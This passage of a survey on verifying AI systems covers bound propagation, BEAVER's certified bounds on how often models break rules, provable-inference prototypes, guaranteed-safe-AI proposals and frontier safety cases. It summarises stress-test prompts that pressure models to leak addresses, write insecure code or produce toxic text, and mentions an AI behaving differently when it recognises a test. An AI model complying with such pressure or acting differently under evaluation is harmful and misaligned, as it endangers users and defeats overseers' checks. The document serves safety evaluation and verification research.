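Verifying large networks also takes a lot of memory, because bound propagation stores large tables alongside the weights. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) split this work between two graphics processors. Storing half of the weights on each processor reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks without changing the bounds. Dividing the calculations as well halved peak memory but required cruder bounds inside the network. In one six-layer network, the resulting bounds were still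 sound but differed from the single-processor bounds by more than 750.

These experiments used fully connected and convolutional networks, not transformers. More processors would let a verifier load a larger transformer, but they would not tighten its bounds on attention. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that in branch-and-bound searches, the adjustable slopes use more memory than the weights.

Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, which is easier to analyse. It has a finite number of states, like the automata that enforce grammars, but each transition also carries a number. Multiplying the numbers along each path that spells out a text, then adding up the results, gives the text's weight, which can represent its probability. Standard algorithms can compare two such automata or check their properties.

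To convert a transformer with one attention layer into an automaton, Agarwal and colleagues rewrite its attention as a calculation that reads one token at a time, then approximate that calculation. The approximation uses a table with one row for every possible beginning of a text and one column for every possible ending, up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two tokens, the table would have about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries, so the method has the same counting problem.

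They also describe a statistical test of whether a model's outputs come from nearly the same distribution as an automaton's. Passing the test supports conclusions about the model with a stated confidence and tolerance. This is weaker than a proof because the model could still produce a forbidden output rarely enough to stay within the tolerance.

### The largest model and the strongest property

GPT-2 small is the largest unmodified language model in this work for which some properties have been proved rather than checked on samples or recorded prompts. The proofs cover slight changes to the vectors near one given prompt. They either bound how far a single attention head's output can move or show that a first-layer head keeps attending most to the same token.

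Researchers have proved properties of a whole text model's answer for smaller classifiers, such as TinyBERT and the six-layer models of Liu and colleagues. These proofs guarantee that the label of one particular sentence stays the same when one word's embedding moves within a small ball. Gross and colleagues proved the strongest property, because theirs concerns correct answers over every possible input, but their transformers have one layer and read four numbers. None of this work proves that an unmodified language model obeys a rule on every ten-token prompt.

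## Bounding how often a language model breaks a rule

Bounding how often a language model breaks a rule on prompts chosen in advance is a more modest goal than proving that it follows the rule on every prompt. This requires an oracle, which is a deterministic test of whether a finished response satisfies the rule. Examples are a search for forbidden words and a program that scans code for known security flaws.

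### What a clean run of samples shows

The simplest method is to generate responses and count the violations. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from a service's past traffic, generates one response to each, and finds no violation. If the true violation rate were 0.1 percent, the chance of finding none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 percent. In general, if n responses contain no violation, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

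Sampling works for a model of any size, and the tester doesn't need access to the weights. But at a violation rate of 0.1 percent, a service with a million requests a day could produce 1,000 violations a day, and lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million samples without a violation. The limit holds only for prompts drawn the same way as the test samples. An attacker searches for prompts that make the model fail, and past traffic may not contain any of them.

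### Searching the most probable responses first

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that gives guaranteed bounds on how often a model breaks a rule when responding to a single prompt. The method uses the fact that the exact probability of a response is the product of the next-token probabilities of its tokens, including the stop token.

BEAVER arranges the possible responses in a tree, where each branch adds one token. At any point in the search, the ends of the branches fall into three groups: finished responses that satisfy the rule, finished responses that violate it, and open texts, which are unfinished or not yet checked. Their probabilities add up to 1. The bounds on the probability that the model's response satisfies the rule are:

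lower bound = total probability of the satisfying responses

upper bound = 1 − total probability of the violating responses

The lower bound assumes that every open text will end in a violation, and the upper bound assumes that none will.

Suppose the satisfying responses found so far have a total probability of 0.6, the violating ones 0.1, and the open texts 0.3. The probability of satisfying the rule is then between 0.6 and 0.9. If the tester calls a prompt "risky" when this probability is below 0.85, the prompt may or may not be risky. BEAVER searches further and splits the open 0.3 into 0.2 satisfying, 0.06 violating and 0.04 still open. The satisfying total is now 0.8 and the violating total 0.16, so the bounds are 0.8 and 0.84. The upper bound is below 0.85, so the prompt is risky whatever the remaining texts contain.

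The search repeats these steps:

1. BEAVER takes the open text with the highest probability.
2. If the text is finished, the oracle checks it.
3. If not, BEAVER runs the network once and adds a branch for each possible next token.
4. It stops when no open text has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε, or when it has used up its budget of network runs.

This is branch and bound, as in the verifiers for ACAS Xu, except that BEAVER splits sets of texts instead of ranges of numbers. The bounds are valid no matter when the search stops. To save memory, BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most probable tokens at each step and adds the probability of the rest to the upper bound, as if they all satisfied the rule.

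Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other search of this kind reaches the tolerance with fewer network runs. A text is never more probable than its beginning, so any such search must run the network on every unfinished text with a probability above ε. BEAVER runs it only on those.

If nothing that follows can undo a violation, BEAVER can lower the upper bound as soon as it reaches the violation, without following the output to its end. In an example from the paper, a user asks for a shell command that lists files, and the rule bans the commands `rm` and `chmod`. These have a total probability of 0.17 as the first word, so the upper bound drops to 0.83 as soon as BEAVER reaches them. If BEAVER has to follow these commands to their ends, the upper bound is still 0.91 when the search stops. An earlier version of the method, described in the abstract of *Beaver*, covered only rules whose violations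 can't be undone. The current version accepts any deterministic oracle.

### Five models under pressure to break the rules

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion weights. Each prompt combined a request with instructions that pressed the model to break the rule, for example by telling it that refusal was not an option. There were three tasks:

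- **Privacy:** the model sees five names with their email addresses, taken from a public collection of emails from the company Enron, and has to complete the address for a sixth name. A response that contains any of 3,294 Enron addresses is a violation.
- **Insecure code:** the model continues a piece of C or C++ code that breaks off just before an insecure line. A detector with 64 rules decides whether the continuation is a violation.
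- **Toxicity:** the model finishes a sentence chosen to provoke it. A response is a violation if Detoxify, a small neural network that scores text for toxicity, gives any part of it from the beginning onwards a score of 0.5 or more.

A prompt counted as safe if the probability of satisfying the rule was at least 0.9, and as risky otherwise. The table adds up the results for all five models, with 300 prompts per model for each task.

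| | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest response | 16 tokens | 32 tokens | 32 tokens |
| Certified risky | 768 | 592 | 969 |
| Certified safe | 641 | 214 | 218 |
| Undecided | 91 | 694 | 313 |
| Risky prompts found, compared with sampling | About the same | 1.2 times as many | 7.6 times as many |
| Average network runs per prompt | 19 | 1,139 | 538 |

The models differed most on toxicity. Qwen3-4B, the smallest, was certifiably risky on 54 of the 300 prompts and safe on 142, while Llama-3.3-70B was risky on 279 and safe on one.

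The sampling method in this comparison, which differs from the statistical one described above, draws whole responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones, so its bounds also hold with certainty. It wastes effort when it draws the same response twice, and when responses vary a lot, each one accounts for only a tiny part of the total probability.

A tester using ordinary statistics would have found many of the same risky prompts quickly. On an average toxicity prompt, at least 68 percent of Gemma-3-12B's responses were toxic. If the true rate were only 10 percent, the chance of five toxic responses in a row would be one in 100,000, so a tester who saw five in a row could be almost sure the rate was higher. The factor of 7.6 therefore measures how much more efficiently BEAVER reaches certainty, not how many risky prompts normal testing would miss.

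### Why so few prompts are certified safe

On the code and toxicity tasks, BEAVER certified only about 14 percent of the prompts as safe, and it left almost half of the code prompts undecided. The label "safe" is generous, since it allows violations in up to 10 percent of responses. BEAVER could not certify a much stricter threshold with these settings, because it discarded an average of 2.4 percent of the probability on code prompts and 1.8 percent on toxicity prompts. For comparison, sampling 3,000 responses to a single prompt and finding no violations would bound its violation rate at about 0.1 percent, though only with 95 percent confidence.

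Certifying a prompt as safe requires finding satisfying responses that make up at least 90 percent of the probability, which is hard when a model can phrase an acceptable answer in many ways. Suppose the model chooses between two equally likely tokens at every step. After ten tokens, there are 1,024 possible texts, each with a probability just below 0.001. The search would stop there under the tolerance of 0.001 that Wadhwa and colleagues used for code and toxicity, without having determined whether the prompt is safe.

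BEAVER has trouble certifying refusals because a model can word them in so many ways. In a separate test with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request in 301 cases. BEAVER certified the answer as safe in one of these cases and as risky in nine, and left the other 291 undecided.

A lower tolerance yields more safe prompts, but each tenfold reduction takes five to seven times as many network runs. For Qwen3-4B on the code task, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the number of safe prompts from 24 to 93 and the average number of runs from 219 to 6,126.

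Changing the sampling settings has a larger effect. The results above are for a temperature of 1, with every token allowed. When Wadhwa and colleagues verified Qwen3-4B at a temperature of 0.7 and allowed only the most probable tokens, 189 of the 300 code prompts were safe and 9 stayed undecided. Such a certificate is useful to a company that runs the model with fixed settings, but it gives little assurance about a model whose weights are public, because anyone who downloads them can choose other settings.

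The length limit is a more basic restriction. BEAVER treats a response that reaches 32 tokens as complete, so one that first becomes toxic at the 33rd token counts as clean. Thirty-two tokens is only a sentence or two, and the number of texts to search grows exponentially with length.

### What the bounds depend on

The bounds are only as meaningful as the oracle. If Detoxify fails to recognise an insult, BEAVER counts it as acceptable. In an earlier test with 318 prompts, raising the toxicity threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of prompts classed as risky for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201. The privacy oracle can't distinguish an email address that the model memorised from one that it guessed using the five examples, which all have the same domain.

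The code detector can also pass a program because the program is incomplete. Wadhwa and colleagues looked at 164 cases in which code that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking drafted in its reasoning passed the detector. In 80 of them, the final answer was certifiably risky. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line, which the model then wrote in its answer.

The calculation is not perfectly repeatable either. Two identical runs gave different verdicts on three to six of the 300 prompts, because the software that ran the model returned slightly different probabilities each time. These small variations also change answers at temperature zero. BEAVER's bounds are therefore certain only for the probabilities it received in a particular run. BEAVER also requires the model's full next-token distributions, so it can be used only on open-weight models or by developers checking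 their own models.

### From single prompts to a distribution of prompts

Wadhwa and colleagues also combine the two approaches. They draw 300 prompts at random from a larger set, count how many BEAVER certifies as risky, and estimate the proportion in the whole set with the standard Clopper–Pearson method. BEAVER certified Llama-3.3-70B as risky on 155 of the 300 code prompts, so with 95 percent confidence, it would certify the model as risky on between 46 and 57 percent of the whole set.

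Only the lower figure is also a bound on the true share of risky prompts. It is a minimum, because BEAVER leaves many prompts undecided and some of those could be risky too. On the privacy task, the lower figure was at least 42 percent for all five models. On the toxicity task, it ranged from 14 percent for Qwen3-4B to 90 percent for Gemma-3-12B.

This certificate gives more information than a single violation rate. A rate of 1 percent could mean that the model fails once in 100 attempts on every prompt, or that it always fails on one prompt in 100. In the second case, an attacker who finds one of those prompts can make the model fail every time.

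However, the prompts come from a set that Wadhwa and colleagues generated by inserting extra instructions into a few templates. For toxicity, the set contains 5,000 prompts. At the speed they report, BEAVER could check all of them in about six hours, so statistics would be unnecessary. Real users' prompts can't be listed this way, so a certificate for them would require a random sample of real traffic. That certificate still wouldn't cover an attacker who invents a new kind of prompt.

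According to Wadhwa and colleagues, other researchers have developed statistical certificates for bias, for conversations with several turns and for agents' choice of tools. They also compare BEAVER with a method by Nazeri and colleagues that gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of harmful output but no upper bound, so it can show that a prompt is risky but not that it is safe. On 50 toxicity prompts with Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER certified 47 as risky, while Wadhwa and colleagues' own version of the other method certified 20.

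### Model checking a shortened process

CaMeLoT uses a model checker to examine an agent's plan. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies a similar tool to the text a language model generates. PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic) is a formal language for statements such as "the probability that the text eventually mentions a man is below 5 percent". The paper's program, LLMChecker, builds a network of states. Each state is a possible text so far, and each transition has the probability of the next token. The model checker then calculates the exact probability of the event described.

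To keep the number of states manageable, LLMChecker follows only the most probable tokens at each step. It selects tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold α or it has k tokens. All other tokens lead to a state that it doesn't explore.

One test started from the prompt "The player won because" and generated five more tokens, with α = 0.8 and k = 15. For Mistral-7B, LLMChecker needed about 255,000 states and more than 13 hours. It found a 3.65 percent probability that the text would lean towards male terms and a 0.3 percent probability that it would lean towards female ones. In another test, the probability that Gemma-7B would continue the opening words of the novel *Lolita* with text close to the original was 33 percent, compared with 6 percent for the smaller Gemma-2B.

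These figures are exact only for the shortened process. If each step keeps 80 percent of the probability, five steps keep 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The longest test had ten tokens and α = 0.6, which could leave as little as 0.6 percent of the probability. A result of zero therefore doesn't show that the real model never produces the event. BEAVER avoids this problem by counting the discarded probability as undecided and including it in the gap between its bounds.

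PCTL can express rules about a text as it develops, such as a requirement that it stay readable after every token. BEAVER's oracle gives only one verdict per response, but it can apply such a rule by checking every prefix of the text, as the toxicity oracle does. PCTL's greater expressiveness therefore offers little practical advantage for the rules in these tests.

### Proving which model answered

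A certificate about a set of weights helps users only if the service they use runs those weights. A provider could send requests to a cheaper model, or an intruder could change the replies, and users would have no reliable way to tell. Outside evaluators also have no reliable way to tell whether the model they tested is the one users get.

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, an open-source prototype that addresses this, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Anthropic had earlier made a public commitment to build such a prototype, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. It works as follows:

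1. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, a kind of fingerprint that doesn't reveal them.
2. The model answers a request.
3. The provider generates a proof that the committed weights, given this prompt, produce this reply.
4. The user checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply, without running the model.

The proof is a zkSNARK, a short cryptographic proof that a calculation was correct. Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the system proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor. It also reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request takes up about 19 megabytes and that an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. The commitment takes 39 minutes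 to prepare and is enough for about 16 million requests.

An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's report as described by Infobae. FlashProve would need about nine seconds. To process the same text, it still uses roughly 70 to 95 times as much processor time as vLLM, a widely used program for running language models.

Checking only a random sample of replies would reduce the computation needed. If a provider had to prove one reply in 100, selected after it had answered, the proofs would take about as much computation as generating all the replies. If the provider had used a different model for 10 percent of its replies, a sample of 30 would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of those replies.

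The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens and only mixture-of-experts models, which use just part of their network for each token. It hides the weights but not the model's structure, and the time it takes to generate a proof could reveal something about the weights.

The proof also covers a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and picks its tokens deterministically, whereas most services use rounded decimal numbers and draw tokens at random. In *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Ticong reports that none of 192 replies generated in the usual way matched the whole-number version's top choice at every position. An honest provider that ran the model normally would therefore fail a strict check. A looser check that tolerates some differences gives weaker assurance.

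FlashProve's trusted base resembles that of the Lean projects described earlier. The team used Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, and wrote a slow verifier in Lean that accepts only statements covered by the proof. A faster C++ verifier, meant for everyday use, has no such proof but agreed with the Lean version in every test. According to Help Net Security, the team doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

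A user also can't combine FlashProve and BEAVER directly, because BEAVER's main results concern replies drawn at random at a temperature of 1, while FlashProve covers deterministic ones. With deterministic generation, each prompt has only one reply, so the user can run the oracle on that reply and doesn't need a bound on its probability.

A FlashProve proof resembles semantic preservation in that it connects a calculation to its result, but it doesn't specify what the result should be. If the committed model answers that 17 divided by 5 is 4 with remainder 2, the proof will confirm that the model gave this answer, even though the answer is wrong.

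## The proposal to require proofs of safety for whole AI systems

FlashProve can confirm which model produced a reply, but not what will happen when someone acts on it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose guarantees about those consequences. They argue that once an AI system is risky or capable enough, its developers should have to show that its effects on the world will stay within acceptable limits. Makers of aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already have to meet similar standards.

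Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't show that an AI system is safe. Testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. They compare AI safety to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison supports theory and measured risk more than proof, since bridge engineers made this progress without machine-checked proofs.

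"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe system as one with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee that the system satisfies the specification, assuming the world model is right. The guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as the verifier gets more computing time.

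### A power-grid controller

Suppose a neural network keeps a small power grid in balance. The grid's frequency should stay close to 50 hertz, and it drops when customers use more power than the generators supply. The numbers in this example are invented.

The world model contains one rule, that every 100 megawatts of missing power lowers the frequency by 0.01 hertz per second, and one assumption, that the shortfall never exceeds 400 megawatts. Demand can change in any way within that limit, so the model doesn't have to predict what customers will do. The safety specification requires the frequency to stay at or above 49.5 hertz.

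For systems like this, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes combining a main controller, here the neural network, with a runtime monitor and a backup controller. If the frequency falls to 49.9 hertz, the monitor switches control to a simple backup program with its own batteries, which needs up to ten seconds to make up the shortfall. In that time the frequency can drop by at most 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 hertz, to 49.5. The specification therefore holds whatever the network does, provided that the 400-megawatt limit includes any shortfall the network causes. Nobody has to verify the network's weights, so this works even if the network is too large for network verifiers.

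This specification is too weak, because a controller could meet it by disconnecting every customer. A second condition could require that customers be no more likely to lose power than if the AI system did nothing. Ammann also suggests this type of comparison. The world model would then need probabilities for events such as the failure of a power station, and the verifier would have to bound a probability.

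The proof also doesn't protect the grid if the world model is wrong. For example, if two power stations break down at once and the shortfall reaches 800 megawatts, the frequency could fall to 49.1 hertz. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a specification proved for those steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one-second steps and an ε of one in a million, this lower bound is about 99.6 percent for an hour and 92 percent for a day.

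One suggestion is to certify a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. But renewing the certificate every hour doesn't reduce the total risk over a day unless each renewal uses new information about the grid.

### How the components are graded

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows the ends of each scale and where the grid example would fall.

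| Component | Lowest level | Grid example | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3, if experts have fully audited it | 5: none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 10 for the frequency condition | 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read and check |

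On the verifier scale, levels 1 to 5 are increasingly thorough kinds of testing. Tests at levels 6 and 7 would cover every input if they ran forever. Dalrymple and colleagues consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough, because at those levels a finite run shows how much the verifier has covered or how likely a failure is. BEAVER's bounds would reach level 9 for a single prompt, but they apply to the text a language model produces and involve no world model.

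A high level for one component can't make up for a low level in another. The frequency proof is short enough to check by hand, but its conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption about the 400-megawatt shortfall.

### What ARIA has funded and changed

Dalrymple launched Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop these ideas at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It has a budget of £59 million, began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. According to Ammann, who has since replaced him as director, the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA invited organisations to use its gatekeeper AI for energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications, and planned to fund a machine-learning team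 from the start of 2026.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work in late 2025 and moved its £18 million to software tools. Ammann explains in the May 2026 programme thesis that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. A gatekeeper also offers little protection if people can get the same capabilities without it, and ARIA says on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

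ARIA also dropped the second phase of its projects on physical systems, although the first-phase projects continue to their planned end. The programme now focuses on open-source tools that would let large numbers of AI agents write and check formal models, specifications and proofs. ARIA funds six more teams to study how specifications can reflect society's values.

The first application is cybersecurity. As a precedent, Ammann cites seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds verified defences, and £2 million to £3 million for a team that attacks them.

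The results on ARIA's programme page are preparatory. A team working on drug supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, modelled the processes mathematically and identified promising uses for AI. No finished AI system with a safety guarantee appears on the page or in Ammann's thesis. Ammann still names energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, but the programme's current work is closer to proving software correct than to guaranteeing the effects of a general-purpose model.

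### Why desired behaviour is hard to specify

A frequency limit is easy to state formally, but "never give harmful advice" is not. Whether advice causes harm can depend on the person's health, what they do next and many other facts. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a weaker rule, that a chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful. A verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases.

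Developers can use a measurable proxy for harm, such as the number of complaints. But a system strongly optimized to reduce complaints may lower the number without reducing harm, for example by making the complaint form hard to find. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Small gaps in a specification therefore become more dangerous as AI systems get better at planning.

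Another option is to learn a specification from people's choices, but several explanations usually fit the same choices. Someone who always takes the train might care about price, comfort or pollution, and a system that infers the wrong reason will choose badly when the options change. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, even unlimited data of most kinds would leave some of this ambiguity.

AI companies currently describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language, in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Both let the model weigh considerations such as usefulness and possible harm. For example, a nurse may need to know what dose of a painkiller is dangerous to protect a patient, while another person may want the same information for self-harm. Such a document can tell the model to consider the context.

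A safety property in Schneider's sense must specify a definite event that must never happen, such as stating a lethal dose. A monitor can enforce an approximation of that rule, but it would also block the answer to the nurse. The behaviour documents handle such cases better, but they don't define a violation in a form a machine can check. Two careful readers can disagree about whether a reply complied, so a verifier has nothing exact to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues assign level 2 of 7 to a natural-language specification interpreted by a black-box AI system.

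Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry's *Toward Verified AI* offers a partial solution, which Dalrymple and colleagues summarise. Nobody can write a complete specification for the part of a self-driving car that recognises pedestrians, but the car as a whole can have a precise one, such as keeping a minimum distance from people. To prove that the car meets it, engineers need conditions that connect the parts, such as how late the recognition system can detect someone and still leave the car time to brake. Seshia and colleagues propose techniques for inferring these conditions, called contracts, automatically.

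This helps when the overall goal is physical and measurable, but much less with a chatbot, whose overall goal is as hard to define as its parts. Dalrymple and colleagues also point to existing attempts to define harm in terms of cause and effect, and to stricter substitute rules that would suffice for safety, such as giving an AI system no incentive to influence the outside world. They reply to critics that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal goal, and that AI systems can help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two specifications differ.

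### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that verification depends on complete sets of rules, which physics, chemistry and biology don't have. Dickson adds that even with such rules, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that developing the necessary biological models would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

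DNA synthesis machines show how much depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. If the specification is a fixed list of forbidden sequences, a verifier can check the machine's software without any model of disease. They also describe a more ambitious system that would reject every sequence with too high a risk of harmful use. The critics' objection is strong against that system, because it would need a model of how molecular structure leads to disease. The fixed list avoids the objection but misses any dangerous sequence not on it.

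Dalrymple and colleagues accept that world models will be imperfect, but reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. It can also allow for a range of human behaviour instead of predicting what people will do, as the grid model does with demand. However, a very cautious model may make it impossible to prove any system safe. If the grid model allowed a shortfall of any size, for example, no backup controller could satisfy the specification.

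Proponents also argue that an AI system that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This reply is weaker because a plan needs to work only in the circumstances its maker chooses, while a safety guarantee has to cover every relevant circumstance. People might also be unable to audit a model inside an AI system.

The supporters' last reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model they are at least written down. This is an advantage because a regulator could ask grid engineers why they chose 400 megawatts, but a written assumption can still be false.

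### From the proof to the deployed system

A proof can also fail to describe the system that people run. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In the grid example, a faulty frequency sensor could keep the monitor from handing over control.

One proposed remedy is to start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a proof that it meets its specification and a way to reveal tampering. Engineers would then prove properties of larger systems from the properties of these parts. Another remedy is to check during operation whether observations still fit the world model, and to hand control to a trusted backup when they don't. Switching the system off instead may be unsafe, as it would be if the system were controlling a moving car.

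Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to write most of these proofs, and propose training a system that interacts only with a theorem prover and learns little about the outside world. The rise in Lean scores between 2025 and 2026 makes this expectation more plausible than it was when they wrote. *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, describes a tool that extracts the method a trained network uses to add numbers and rewrites it as Python code. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the code adds all numbers correctly. This is a much easier case than a language model, because the guarantee applies only to the Python code and addition has a complete specification.

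Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to review. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes AI-written verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for other safety work, partly because narrow, verified tools would struggle to compete with generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that much of the work would have to be done only once, since developers could reuse specifications and verification methods for new systems. They also recommend pursuing proofs alongside testing and other safeguards.

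### Safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a different kind of assurance, in which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses the term for an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular kind of deployment. OpenAI applies the idea to training and calls it an "aspirational north star", because the company doesn't yet know how to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

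OpenAI's guidelines require the document to cover three safeguards: training that discourages misbehaviour, containment of the model, and live monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review process. Another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims, and the company needs a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new problem undermines the case. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. After a serious incident, the company must publish its findings.

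The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases. It has since proposed that all companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce this.

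Software can check every step of a formal proof, but people have to judge a safety case because its steps can rest on test results, past experience or expert opinion. Like a search for counterexamples, the dissenting report can expose flaws in the argument but can't confirm that it is sound. In an outline of possible safety cases, researchers at Anthropic call a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's real-world safety "probably infeasible". They aim instead for a clear, checkable argument, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

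A safety case can combine a proof with other evidence. For the power grid, it could include the proof that the frequency stays at or above 49.5 hertz. It would also present evidence for the proof's assumptions, such as years of records on the largest shortfalls, tests of the batteries and sensors, and the reasons for believing that two power stations will not fail at once.
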